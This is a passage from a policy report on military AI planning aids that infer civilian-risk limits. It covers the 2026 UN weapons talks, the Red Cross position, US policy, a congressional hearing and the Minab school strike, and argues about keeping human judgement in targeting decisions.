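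Even a sceptical officer will adopt bad limits if procedure allows only ten seconds for each one, or requires officers to accept the aid's figure unless they can prove it wrong. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedure.

### Where governments and the Red Cross stand

International talks have focused on weapons. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

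According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the text at about two in the morning on the last night of drafting would have had states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were gone. The final text leaves the legal status of any future instrument open. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for the result. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted a large majority for binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, says the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line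 with existing law.

Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A planning aid that only drafts plans will probably fall outside whatever text the states write by 2028.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to attack people, and to restrict all others. It also believes decision-support software should support human judgement without replacing it. People have to make the legal assessments because the legal duties are theirs. An inferred risk limit could fit that position as advice to the commander, but not as the decision.

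The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, does cover planning aids. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limitations, so that they are less likely to trust it too readily. The declaration is not binding, and a commander would not learn from training alone where an inferred risk limit came from.

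In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Some members of Congress are more worried. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the notice for a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing on 16 September, lists decision-support systems alongside autonomous targeting tools and raises concerns about the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. The witnesses included staff of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment.

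Witnesses told the hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The same doubt applies to the commander's signature. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

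The deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during Operation Epic Fury has become part of this argument. Oliverio links the witnesses' warning to a March Military Times article that connected the strike with doubts about the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. That connection does not establish that software selected the school or that the people who approved the strike relied on it. Whether or not software was involved, a risk limit might not have helped. If the planners believed the building was military and empty of civilians, they would have expected no civilian deaths, and the strike would have fallen within any limit, whether stated by a commander or inferred by software. The duty to verify the target is the safeguard against such an error.
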